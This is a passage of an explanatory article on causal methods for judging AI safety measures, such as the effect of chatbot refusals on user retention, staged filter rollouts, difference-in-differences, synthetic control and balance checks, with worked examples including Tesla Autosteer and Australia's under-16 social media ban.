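$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_1}\left[\sum_{A_i=1}\big(Y_i - m(X_i)\big) \;-\; \sum_{A_i=0}\frac{e(X_i)}{1-e(X_i)}\big(Y_i - m(X_i)\big)\right].$$

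The first sum compares what refused users did with what $m$ predicts they would have done if the model had answered. If $m$ is accurate, the analyst needs only this sum.

The second sum corrects errors in $m$, as the weighted errors did for the router logs. Those errors can be measured only in answered conversations, which have a different mix of prompts from the refused ones, so the weight $e/(1-e)$ adjusts the answered mix to match. Among 100 conversations with a propensity score of 0.9, about 90 are refused and 10 answered, so each answered conversation gets a weight of 9 to represent nine refused ones.

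Suppose a model receives 300 blunt prompts, of which it refuses 90%, and 700 mild ones, of which it refuses 10%. When the model answers, 20% of users with blunt prompts and 50% of users with mild prompts continue. A refusal lowers each of these rates by 10 points. In the log, 16.2% of refused users continue, compared with 48.6% of the others, a plain difference of −32.5 points. In the table, a crude prediction ignores the difference between blunt and mild prompts.

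| Prediction of continuing, $m$ | Propensity score, $e$ | First part | Correction subtracted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | −10.0 | 0 | −10.0 |
| Accurate | Crude | −10.0 | 0 | −10.0 |
| Crude | Accurate | −32.5 | −22.5 | −10.0 |
| Crude | Crude | −32.5 | 0 | −32.5 |

Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is right on average if either prediction is. In *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026) quote a textbook that says such methods give "two chances to get it right", but they stress that both chances depend on having recorded every confounder. If the log doesn't record which prompts are blunt, the analyst can only get the result in the last row.

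### One conversation through the formula

Kireyev works through a real conversation with a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. A user asked for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto* in which one character hypnotises her cousin to act like a dog. The model refused and the user left. The outcome model predicted a 29.3% chance that a user with this prompt would continue after an answer, so the conversation adds 0 − 0.293 = −0.293 to the first sum.

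The same prompt appears ten times in the log, with nine refusals and one answer. The user who got the answer also left. For that conversation the predicted chance of continuing was 37.1% and the propensity score was 0.497. Its contribution, including the minus sign in front of the second sum, is

$$-\frac{0.497}{0.503}\times(0 - 0.371) \approx +0.37.$$

Kireyev split the data into five parts and made each prediction with models trained on the other four, so the two conversations have different predictions despite their identical prompt. The answered conversation raises the estimate because its user left too, which suggests that people who send such prompts often leave anyway. Adding these contributions for all 36,410 conversations with this model and dividing by the 5,943 refusals gives an estimate of −13.4 points.

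A propensity score near 0.5 is surprising for a prompt that the model refused nine times out of ten. If the true probability of refusal is 0.9, the answered conversation should have a weight of 9 and add 3.3 instead of 0.37. The fitted propensity model has evidently averaged this prompt with others that are nearby in the embedding. For prompts like this, the result depends more on the outcome prediction than on the randomness in the model's replies.

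### What users did after a refusal

Four of the models appear in two datasets, which makes 19 combinations of model and dataset. Kireyev set six aside because their estimates were too imprecise. Five had too few refusals. The sixth, Llama-2-13b-chat, refused 68% of risky prompts, but its refusals were so predictable that few answers were comparable. Models with the strictest refusals can therefore be the hardest to study this way.

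The table shows the other 13, in percentage points. WildGuard is an open classifier that Kireyev used as an alternative judge of refusals. WildChat (A) is a sample of general traffic and WildChat (B) is a larger collection of risky prompts, but both analyses use only prompts that score above 0.01.

| Model and data | Near-duplicate pairs | Doubly robust estimate (95% interval) | Doubly robust, WildGuard labels |
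|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023, WildChat (B) | −30.6 | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | −13.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Nov. 2023, WildChat (B) | −11.9 | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | −11.8 |
| Vicuna-33b, LMSYS | −12.8 | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | −13.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Jan. 2024, WildChat (B) | −3.8 | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | −6.8 |
| GPT-4o, WildChat (A) | −8.0 | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | −5.4 |
| Vicuna-13b, LMSYS | −1.6 | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) | −1.8 |
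| GPT-4o, WildChat (B) | −2.1 | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) | −2.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, WildChat (B) | −6.2 | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) | −2.8 |
| Koala-13b, LMSYS | −10.6 | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) | −2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, WildChat (A) | −1.5 | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) | +2.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, WildChat (B) | −0.1 | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) | 0.0 |
| Llama-13b, LMSYS | +1.5 | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) | −2.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, WildChat (B) | +7.0 | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) | +8.9 |

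In seven combinations, users were clearly less likely to continue after a refusal, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points, while the other six show no clear effect. The adjustment often changed the estimate a lot. For Koala-13b, it reduced the gap from 21 points to 3, because people who send prompts that the model refuses tend to leave early anyway.

Kireyev argues that the effect of a refusal depends on the users as well as the model, since the estimate for the same version of GPT-4o is −7.6 in one dataset and −2.9 in the other. This is plausible, but the two intervals overlap, so chance could explain the difference. The precision test, which required an interval no more than 12 points wide, was also lenient because Kireyev applied it before allowing for people who appear in the log many times. With that allowance, four of the 13 intervals fail the test.

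The only sizeable positive estimate is for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If every conversation were independent, its interval would run from +6.0 to +10.3, and refusals would seem to keep users around. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users, reporting that 78% of non-empty messages after a GPT-3.5 Turbo refusal repeated the request or tried to get around the refusal. But the share is also 78% across all 13 combinations, so it can't explain why the GPT-3.5 Turbo estimate is different.

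Empty messages are a better explanation. They made up 41% of the messages that followed a refusal by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and at most 5.5% for any other model. An empty message makes the model reply again, and the new reply often contained what the model had just refused to produce. Kireyev counted these messages as continued use. The paper's figures imply that about 32% of users continued after a refusal, compared with an expected 24% if the model had answered. Without the empty messages, the rates would be roughly 19% and 24%, and the estimated effect of a refusal would change from +8 points to about −5.

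### How much of a refusal is luck?

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often refusals change when the prompt stays the same. Four small open models answered 876 harmful prompts five times each at several temperatures, and a judge labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. At a temperature of 1, the label changed at least once for 13% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model. Some of these changes came from the judge rather than the model. At a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely text, the label still changed for 5% to 12% of prompts.

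For most harmful prompts, all five draws gave the same decision. The prompts that varied were often borderline ones, especially requests for copyrighted text. Results that rely on this randomness will mainly describe the prompts that varied and reveal little about requests that a model almost always refuses.

Kireyev's propensity scores also suggest that most of the variation in refusals comes from differences between prompts. In the WildChat data, the scores ranked a randomly chosen refused conversation above an answered one 88% to 95% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if refusals were pure luck. The study's conclusions therefore depend on the embedding and the moderation score capturing every difference between prompts that affects both refusals and whether users continue.

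Two of Kireyev's matched prompts give reason to doubt that the randomness in a model's replies can replace a coin toss. One asked for "something bad" to say when cursing at neighbours, and the other for "something harmful" to say when destroying someone's house. Their embeddings are very similar, but a model could easily treat them differently because of the wording. Suppose half the people who send some request add "for my novel". The model refuses 40% of the prompts with the phrase and 60% of those without it. Whether or not they are refused, 50% of the users who add the phrase continue, compared with 30% of the rest. If the embedding doesn't capture the phrase, 38% of refused users continue, compared with 42% of the others, so refusals appear to have an effect of −4 points when they have none. This false effect is larger in size than the −2.9 points for GPT-4o, but far smaller than the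 −17.4 for the first GPT-4.

Social media researchers have met this problem before. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review, gives the example of censorship, where what people write affects both whether a censor deletes it and how much they post later. The main assumption, according to the review, is that analysts can measure the hidden confounders from the text. *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (2019) trained embeddings to keep whatever predicts the treatment and the outcome, whereas Kireyev used a general-purpose embedding. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space* (2026) shows when an embedding can replace a document, assuming that only the mix of topics matters, but refusals often depend on phrasing within a single topic.

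The choice of adjustment method also affects the estimate. *Adjusting for Confounders with Text* (2020) compared several ways of adjusting for text, including in a study of whether people post less after a moderator removes a post. The estimates differed notably, even between models that predicted the treatment about equally well.

Data can't confirm ignorability, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, so Kireyev calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn each result. In six of the 13 combinations, it would have to make the odds of refusal more than three times as high for one prompt as for its match. But two of those six are Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini in WildChat (A), where the main analysis found no clear effect. Their high thresholds come from matching on the moderation score alone, which paired a prompt about world destruction with one about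 the facial nerve.

### Settings, labels and second attempts

Differences in settings can also undermine the comparison. Visitors to the LMSYS site could change the temperature, and the log doesn't record what they chose. Someone who experiments with the settings may get refusals at a different rate and also be more inclined to keep chatting. WildChat avoids this problem because at least 99.6% of its conversations used the same temperature.

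The labels are uncertain as well. Kireyev's two judges agree on 89% of first replies. Random labelling errors would usually shrink the estimates, but these errors may not be random, because a reply such as "I can't do that, but here is something similar" may both confuse a judge and keep a user interested. With WildGuard's labels, six of the seven clear effects remain. The exception is Vicuna-13b, whose result is the weakest of the seven because it also shows almost no effect in the near-duplicate pairs. For GPT-4o-mini in WildChat (A), WildGuard labelled 82% of the supposed refusals as answers.

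Repeated attempts by the same person may be a larger problem. In the three largest groups of conversations, the two conversations in a near-duplicate pair came from the same internet address 77% to 84% of the time. In one pair, the user sent the same question twice in a month, leaving after a refusal and continuing after an answer. Comparing people with themselves removes many differences between users, but someone who gets a refusal may open a new conversation and try again. The first conversation then looks abandoned in the log even though the user is still trying.

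In an extreme case, a model refuses a prompt half the time, every refused user starts again until they get an answer, and 40% then continue the conversation. The continuation rate is 0% after refusals and 40% after answers, so refusals appear to reduce continuation by 40 points even though every refused user came back. WildChat records times and hashed IP addresses, so researchers could count how many refused users returned within an hour.

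### Continued use is not harm

Even a perfect estimate of continued use would not show whether refusals make anyone safer. Kireyev's measure counts a person looking for weapon instructions as a lost user if they give up after a refusal, and as a retained user if they keep trying until the model provides them. Kireyev acknowledges that companies shouldn't use the results to maximise engagement, and recommends that they also report the harm refusals prevent.

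Continuing a conversation doesn't mean that a user is satisfied, either. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a student who asked ChatGPT to answer a job-interview question as if it were the applicant. It declined, and the student reworded the request and got a useful reply. Another student, whose colouring book ChatGPT couldn't see, replied "dumbass" and left. A user who gets a complete answer at once and leaves happy is counted the same way as that student.

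To evaluate refusals as a safety measure, researchers would need to measure a different outcome, such as whether the user eventually obtained the dangerous content. They could use the logs to check later attempts with the same model, but not searches elsewhere.

### Keeping the reply that nobody saw

A company can get much closer to a real coin toss by generating two replies to each prompt, showing one at random and storing both. This exposes users to no extra risk, because picking at random between two replies gives users the same mix of replies as generating only one. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) shows how to analyse such records. To study refusals, the analyst keeps only the conversations in which exactly one of the two replies was a refusal.

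If a model refuses a prompt with probability $q$, the chance that the user sees a refusal while the unseen reply is an answer is $q(1-q)$. The chance of the reverse is $(1-q)q$, which is the same. The two groups therefore contain the same mix of prompts on average, and the analyst doesn't need to know $q$ or even read the prompts. With the 300 blunt and 700 mild prompts from before, the expected numbers are:

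| Reply shown | Reply not shown | Blunt prompts | Mild prompts | Users who continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Answer | 27 | 63 | 31.0% |
| Answer | Refusal | 27 | 63 | 41.0% |
| Refusal | Refusal | 243 | 7 | 10.8% |
| Answer | Answer | 3 | 567 | 49.8% |

Comparing the first two rows gives the correct effect of −10 points, even if nobody recorded which prompts were blunt. Comparing the last two would bring back the whole bias. The method achieves what overlap weighting did for the mammography study, but its weights come from the sampler and account for every confounder, recorded or not. It requires a second reply for every prompt and leaves a smaller sample, since only 180 of the 1,000 conversations count.

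An evaluator can also generate the extra replies later if the same version of the model is still available and the full input and temperature were recorded. Athey and colleagues suggest checking whether the rerun matches the original service. If it does, then among prompts that the model refuses in, for example, 30% of reruns, about 30% of the original replies should also be refusals.

Reruns could also test Kireyev's embedding. Athey and colleagues point out that a reply nobody saw can't affect a user. So if an unseen refusal still helps predict who leaves, after adjustment for the reply shown and the recorded features, the features have probably missed something about the prompt or the user. Several models in the LMSYS data have published weights, so outside researchers could try this, although they would have to guess the temperature.

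Storing both replies doesn't separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of its phrasing. In Kireyev's data for the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals led to a drop of 16.6 points and long ones to a drop of 9.6.

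## What if the measure is switched on for everyone, or for one group at a time?

A company that switches a filter on for every user at once has no users left without it, so it can only compare the new failure rate with the old one. Governments have the same problem when a law covers a whole country. Starting with one group gives a better comparison if the group left out shows what would have happened to the first group without the filter.

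### What else changed?

If failures fall from 10% to 6% after a filter starts, a before-and-after comparison credits the filter with all four points. It assumes that the rate would otherwise have stayed at 10%, but many other things can move it:

- **Users.** A chatbot that gains a million casual users in September will probably have a lower failure rate, because a smaller share of its conversations are risky.
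- **News.** After a report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, curious readers may try to make it do so again.
- **The model.** During the experiment in *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026), a design platform replaced its usual mix of models with a single newer one. Server errors in the comparison group fell from 1.303% to 0.328%. The change that the researchers were testing made errors about 16% more common than in that group, but a before-and-after comparison would have suggested that it prevented about 70% of them.
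- **The detector.** Suppose true failures fall from 10% to 8%, but the company also upgrades the program that counts them, which now catches 90% of failures instead of 60%. Recorded failures rise from 6% to 7.2%.
- **The spike that prompted the measure.** Companies tend to act after a bad month, and the next month would often have been better anyway, through regression to the mean.

OpenAI's production estimates for its October 2025 update share this weakness.

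Sometimes nobody has measured the earlier period in the same way. In December 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gained image editing. Users made sexualised pictures of real people on a huge scale, and X moved image generation behind a paid tier. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, found such abuse in about 3% of 50,000 conversations in which Grok made an image. They collected these conversations after the restriction, between 19 February and 27 March 2026, so we can't tell from their figure whether it had reduced the share.

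With a long record of earlier results, researchers can use an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to those results and then checks for a sudden jump or a change of slope. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used one to study how the release of GPT-5 affected discussion in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. This method can account for steady drift, but not for another event in the same week. A trend that was already speeding up can also look like an effect. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of programmers at one company, a simple comparison over time also showed effects for August 2025, a month with no model release.

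### Tesla's Autosteer and the missing miles

In May 2016, a Tesla driver died in Florida while using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigated and found no defect. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed the case, also stated that Tesla's crash rate fell by almost 40% after Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane, was installed. Fortune (2017) reported that Elon Musk publicised the figure the same day.

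NHTSA counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, in 43,781 cars that all had Autopilot by the end of the study period. It included every mile driven after Autosteer was installed, whether or not Autosteer was steering. NHTSA published neither the crash totals nor the mileage. Quality Control Systems Corp., a Maryland research firm, had to sue to get them, and published its results in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

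The arithmetic was right, since NHTSA's data contain 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterward. The rate fell by 39%, from 1.33 to 0.81 crashes per million miles. But many of the miles driven before installation were missing from the data. NHTSA had asked for each car's mileage at installation. The data instead gave the last reading before installation and the first one after it, and often one or both were absent.

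| What the data contained | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching readings, so exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
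| Other combinations | 135 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | −0.1 |

In the third and fourth rows, NHTSA counted 18 crashes before installation but no miles, which raised the "before" crash rate. Without these two groups of cars, the drop in the crash rate is 6% instead of 39%.

The second row has a different problem, which is that NHTSA left out the miles driven between the two readings. These came to about 2.6 times the "before" miles it counted. If the cars drove all of those miles before installation, their crash rate rose by about 60% afterwards, but if they drove them all after installation, it fell by about 77%.

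In the first row, the only complete one, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This doesn't show that Autosteer caused crashes. The row covers 13% of the cars, and Quality Control Systems Corp. doubted the data because cars with more miles appeared less likely to have crashed. All the rows also have a selection problem. A car had to survive long enough to receive Autosteer, so the data could include crashes that wrote cars off after they received it, but not before. This makes the "before" rate too low.

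Even with perfect mileage records, this would still have been a before-and-after comparison. Tesla had also added automatic emergency braking and other safety features over time, so some of the earlier miles were driven without them.

### Subtracting the change in an untreated group

NHTSA could have asked for the same data on Teslas of the same models and years that never had Autopilot. It could then have subtracted the change in their crash rate from the change in the Autopilot cars' crash rate, a method called difference-in-differences.

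Suppose a company switches on a filter in some regions and not in others. Failures fall from 10% to 6% in the treated regions and from 8% to 7% in the untreated ones. The estimated effect is

$$(6 - 10) - (7 - 8) = -4 - (-1) = -3 \text{ points}.$$

The calculation can also start from the gaps between the groups. Before the filter, the treated regions failed two points more often than the untreated ones, and that gap was all selection bias because neither group had the filter. Afterwards, the treated regions failed one point less often. If the selection bias is still two points, the effect is −1 − 2 = −3 points.

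The assumption that it would have stayed the same is called parallel trends. With $G=1$ for the treated group and $G=0$ for the untreated one, it is

$$E[Y_{\text{after}}(0) - Y_{\text{before}}(0) \mid G=1] = E[Y_{\text{after}}(0) - Y_{\text{before}}(0) \mid G=0].$$

The groups can differ in unrecorded ways, as long as those differences add the same amount to the failure rate in both periods.

*A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment* (Ding and Li, 2019) points out that the meaning of "the same amount" depends on the scale. Suppose the untreated regions had gone from 2% to 1% instead. If both groups would have lost one point without the filter, the treated regions would have reached 9%, and the effect is still −3 points. But if both rates would have halved, the treated regions would have reached 5%, and the filter raised their rate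 by one point. When the groups start at very different rates, an analyst needs a reason to measure change in points rather than proportions, or the reverse.

Nobody can observe what the treated regions would have done without the filter, but analysts can check whether the groups moved together earlier. In *Double-Robust Estimation in Difference-in-Differences with an Application to Traffic Safety Evaluation*, Li and Li (2019) propose this check for a study of rumble strips on Pennsylvania roads. They apply the same calculation to two periods before anyone installed the strips, when the estimated effect should be close to zero. In the filter example, rates a month earlier of 11% in the treated regions and 9% in the others would be reassuring, because the gap was already two points. Rates of 7% and 8% would not be, because the treated regions had just become three points worse relative to the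 others.

The earlier periods must also be free of the measure. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) studied how Google's international expansion of its AI summaries in August 2024 affected Reddit. Google had launched the summaries in the United States that May, so they were already in use during part of the supposedly untreated period. The researchers therefore planned a second check using only January to April.

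Like the placebo analysis in the mammography study, such a test can miss a large bias if the data are noisy. Something new can also affect one group in the month the filter starts.

### Australia's ban for under-16s

In December 2025, Australia began requiring ten social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed 436 adolescents just before the ban and 408 of them about three months later. Their counts give these shares of daily users:

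| Age at the second survey | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | 51.1% | 49.2% | −1.8 points |
| 14–15 | 77.7% | 69.3% | −8.4 points |
| 16 and over | 80.0% | 88.7% | +8.7 points |

Comparing 14- and 15-year-olds with the oldest group gives a difference-in-differences estimate of −17 points. A rough 95% interval, which ignores that the surveys followed the same people, runs from −30 to −4.

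Barnes and colleagues did not make this calculation. Their planned analysis, a regression discontinuity at age 16, estimated the effect on daily use at −5 points. The interval is wide, from −92 to +83 points, because only 87 adolescents were close enough to the cutoff to count. They concluded that there was little evidence of an immediate substantial reduction.

The −17-point estimate is more precise but harder to trust. Half of it comes from the rise among older teenagers. If daily use was rising among all teenagers that season, the ban may have prevented a similar rise among the younger ones. If the rise was limited to the older group, the effect is closer to −8 points or smaller. One earlier survey would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the study has only two. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the official evaluation, also has only two, and compares November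 and December 2025 with March and April 2026.

The ban may also have changed what teenagers were willing to report, much as a new detector would. Screenshots from some participants matched the time they reported spending on social media, which makes this less worrying.

### When the worst group goes first

Companies often start a measure where the problem is worst. Suppose the company in the filter example chose its treated regions because they had just reached 10%. If the two-point gap was due entirely to chance, those regions would have fallen to 7% without the filter, like the others, and the filter's effect is only −1 point. Difference-in-differences still gives −3 points, because it assumes the whole gap would have lasted.

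The alternative is to adjust for last month's failure rate, as one would for any other confounder. The analyst looks at the untreated regions and estimates how much of a one-point difference in one month remains in the next. Call this share $\beta$. The estimate becomes

$$(6-7) - \beta\,(10-8) = -1 - 2\beta.$$

If half of each difference remains, $\beta = 0.5$ and the effect is −2 points. If all of it remains, the effect is −3 points, the same as difference-in-differences gives.

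The adjustment is right if ignorability holds given last month's rate, and difference-in-differences is right if the gap reflects lasting differences between the regions. Ding and Li prove that, when the treated group started worse and $\beta$ is below 1, difference-in-differences always gives the more favourable estimate of a measure meant to reduce failures. If either assumption holds, the true effect therefore lies between −3 and −2. Both assumptions could fail if the company chose the regions partly because its local staff expected more trouble next month, and the true effect could then be outside that range.

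### Releasing in random order

Software companies already release many features in stages. Chowdhury's *Evaluating Generative AI Through Quasi-Experimental Design* describes these staged releases as an overlooked chance to evaluate the features. For example, a social network might introduce AI moderation in some regions first because it lacks the computing power to cover them all at once. But selection bias returns if the company chooses the order, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

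Drawing the rollout order at random is an easy fix. Suppose a company has 12 regions and adds the filter to three a month. Every region has it by the fourth month, and each month until then provides a randomised comparison. There are 220 ways to choose the first three regions, so if the filter does nothing, the draw has a 1 in 220 chance of picking the three that will improve most.

The comparison needs regions that don't have the filter yet. Suppose the filter cuts failures by one point in its first month and by three from its second month on, as the company tunes it. In the second month of the release, failures fall by one point in a region that has just started and by a further two in a region that started a month earlier. An analyst who uses the earlier region as the untreated group will estimate that the filter raises failures by one point. Once every region has the filter, the staged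 release can't provide any more evidence about its long-term effect.

Waiting groups can also run out when people choose for themselves whether to adopt a tool. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* compared developers who used AI with those who did not, but only 36 developers had even one month without recorded AI use after the last model release.

### One country or one platform

A law usually applies to one country, and there may be no other single country that matches it well. The synthetic control method instead compares it with a weighted average of several countries without the law. The weights are positive, add up to 1, and are chosen so that the average follows the country with the law as closely as possible before the law takes effect.

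Suppose a country's failure rates in the three months before the measure is switched on are 9%, 10% and 11%. Over the same months, country A has 6%, 8% and 10%, and country B has 12% every month. Neither matches the treated country, but an equal mix of the two matches exactly. If A and B have rates of 9% and 13% after the switch, the mix predicts that the treated country would have had a rate of 11% without the measure. If its actual rate is 8%, the estimated effect is −3 points.

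In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) applied this method to AI-generated sexual images of real people, made without their consent. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes publishing such images a crime. A week later, MrDeepfakes, a major site for them, shut down. On each of three other sites, the researchers compared the sections for such images with a weighted mix of other pornographic sections.

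| Section | Average weekly change in posts | Rank among placebo tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |

To judge whether chance could explain a change, they repeated the analysis on each comparison section as if it were the treated one. They then ranked the sections by how sharply each departed from its synthetic control after April, relative to how well the two had matched before. A section would rank first among 51 by chance about 2% of the time. For 4chan, even first place would happen by chance 10% of the time, so that evidence is weak however large the change. The site had also been offline for most of the two weeks before the vote.

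The results show no sign that the law and the shutdown reduced activity on these sites, but they are less convincing evidence that the two events caused the increase. On Website A, posts began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Users may have anticipated the law, or a British deadline for online safety rules that month may have affected posting. AI image tools were also improving, which even without the law would increase posts in AI sections but not in the others.

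People who moved from MrDeepfakes also can't easily account for the whole increase. According to the study's figures, that site had collected 48,734 posts in seven years, or about 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many a week.

### When blocked users go elsewhere

All these methods assume that the measure leaves the untreated group alone. When it doesn't, statisticians call the problem interference.

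Suppose two regions each have 100 harmful replies a day. A filter in the first blocks 40 of them, but some of the blocked users connect through the second region and get 30 harmful replies there. The first region now has 60 and the second 130. Difference-in-differences estimates the effect as −40 − 30 = −70 a day, but the total has fallen only from 200 to 190.

Something like this may have happened in Britain. Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that access to pornographic sites fell by 30% to 50% after age checks began there, and that subscriptions to some virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by more than 1,000%. If researchers count visits by apparent location, they leave a British user's VPN visits out of Britain's total and may add them to the total for a country without age checks.

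In Australia, borrowed accounts can have the same effect. Between 9% and 29% of under-16s, depending on the platform and age group, said they used someone else's account. If a 14-year-old uses a 17-year-old sister's account, the platform's records show less use by under-16s and more by older teenagers. Surveying both of them avoids this error if they answer honestly.

Interference can also work through friends. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, found that Australian teenagers wanted two out of three of their peers to comply before they did. Compliance later fell to about 5%. A trial that banned a random tenth of the pupils in each school might therefore find no effect, even if pupils would keep to a ban that everyone followed. Older teenagers are also a doubtful comparison group, because their friends may have left the platforms.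 A policy brief from the German research network ECONtribute (2026) describes a survey that instead used American teenagers, whom the Australian ban is much less likely to affect.

Evaluators can reduce interference by assigning the measure to whole schools or countries instead of individual users, so that fewer people have friends or spare accounts in the other group. But this leaves fewer units to randomise. An AI company with 100 million users may have only a few dozen countries to assign, and determined attackers can use a VPN to appear to be in a different one.

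## Which checks can reveal bias that remains after adjustment?

Adjusting for recorded features relies on ignorability, which analysts cannot test from the data alone because it concerns how treated cases would have turned out without the measure. In the thousand conversations, the classifier sent 160 high-risk conversations to the safer model, which failed in 24 of them. The log does not show whether the usual model would have failed in 48 of those conversations, in which case the safer model halved the failures, or in 24, in which case it did not change the number of failures.

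Analysts can still look for signs of bias, such as groups that differ before the measure starts or an "effect" on something the measure can't influence. Each check detects only some kinds of bias.

### Comparing the groups' features

A balance check compares the recorded features of treated and untreated cases. *Conditional Balance Tests* (Bicalho, Bouyamourn and Dunning, 2022) gives the example of a drug that sicker patients are more likely to take, but that men and women take equally often. An analyst who has recorded only gender will find no imbalance, even though the patients who took the drug are much sicker. A check can also raise a false alarm when the groups differ on a feature unrelated to the outcome.

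Bicalho and colleagues therefore weight each difference by how well the feature predicts the outcome. In simplified form, their statistic is

$$\sum_j b_j\,\big(\bar X_j^{\text{treated}} - \bar X_j^{\text{untreated}}\big),$$

where $b_j$ is the difference in failure rate that goes with feature $j$ among untreated cases. In the thousand conversations, 80% of the routed conversations and 5% of the others are high-risk, and the usual model fails 28 points more often in high-risk conversations. The product, 0.75 × 28, is 21.0 points, which is the whole selection bias. If 70% of the routed users and 50% of the others were on phones, but phone users got no more bad replies, that imbalance would add nothing.

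After adjustment, a balance check is informative only about features that the adjustment left out. Overlap weighting, for instance, makes the groups match on every feature in its model, so a match on those features is no evidence that it worked. A balance check also can't detect a confounder that nobody recorded. When the log didn't distinguish acute from milder high-risk conversations, the groups matched perfectly on recorded risk, but the usual model would have failed in about 34% of the routed high-risk conversations, compared with 15% of those that weren't routed.

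Checking for imbalance in a feature that predicts little can make a design look sounder than it is. Political scientists often treat very close elections as if chance had picked the winner. Devin Caughey and Jasjeet Sekhon (2011) found that narrow winners and losers of US House races were alike in many ways, such as voter turnout, but differed in whether their party already held the seat. A later study checked this feature in many other countries and found no imbalance. But Bicalho and colleagues calculate that in that study's close elections, the incumbent party's vote share had an average correlation of only 0.02 with its share at the previous election. In close House races the correlation was 0.24. The reassuring results from other countries are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

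### Comparing a version with itself

Software companies routinely run A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. Any difference must come from chance or from a fault in the experiment. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes such a test on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks AI models by users' votes. In March 2025, researchers entered two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance can explain the gap. But a developer who entered both copies and published only the better score would have gained 17 points without improving the model.

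A single random split of users is weak evidence, so an evaluator might split the same users at random 1,000 times. About 50 splits should show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. If each user sent four messages with identical outcomes and the analyst treated the messages as independent, the true standard error would be twice the reported one, and about 330 splits would show a significant difference.

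Random splits can't reveal selection bias because they replace the process that chose the cases. To test a router, the company can instead keep the classifier running but let the usual model answer every conversation. In the thousand conversations, the gap between flagged and unflagged ones would then be 21.0 points, all of it selection bias. The analyst can apply the planned adjustment to these results. If the remaining gap is too large to be due to chance, the adjustment has left some bias.

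While a company is still building the safer model, it can run this test without withholding anything from users. Later, it would have to withhold the safer model from people who may need it. The test also can't detect bias that the measure itself causes, for instance by driving some users away, and its results may not hold after the classifier changes.

### Counting the cases

If the measure drives users away, the treated group may be smaller than planned. According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, the company checks group sizes before it shows anyone an experiment's results, and about 6% of its experiments fail this check. In one of them, the MSN website increased the number of rotating cards in a picture display from 12 to 16. Some users engaged so much with the new version that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them from the data, which made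 engagement appear to fall. After the team fixed this, the result reversed.

Microsoft uses a chi-square test, which compares the actual counts with the expected ones, and sets its threshold at p < 0.0005 to avoid false alarms. That is sensible for a company with huge experiments, but it could mislead a smaller one. In an earlier example, a useless warning drove away 100 of 1,000 users and appeared to prevent a third of failures. With 1,000 users left in the other group, the test gives

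$$\chi^2 = \frac{(900-950)^2}{950} + \frac{(1000-950)^2}{950} \approx 5.3,$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. The experiment would pass Microsoft's check. The same 10% loss would fail it only with about 2,300 users per group.

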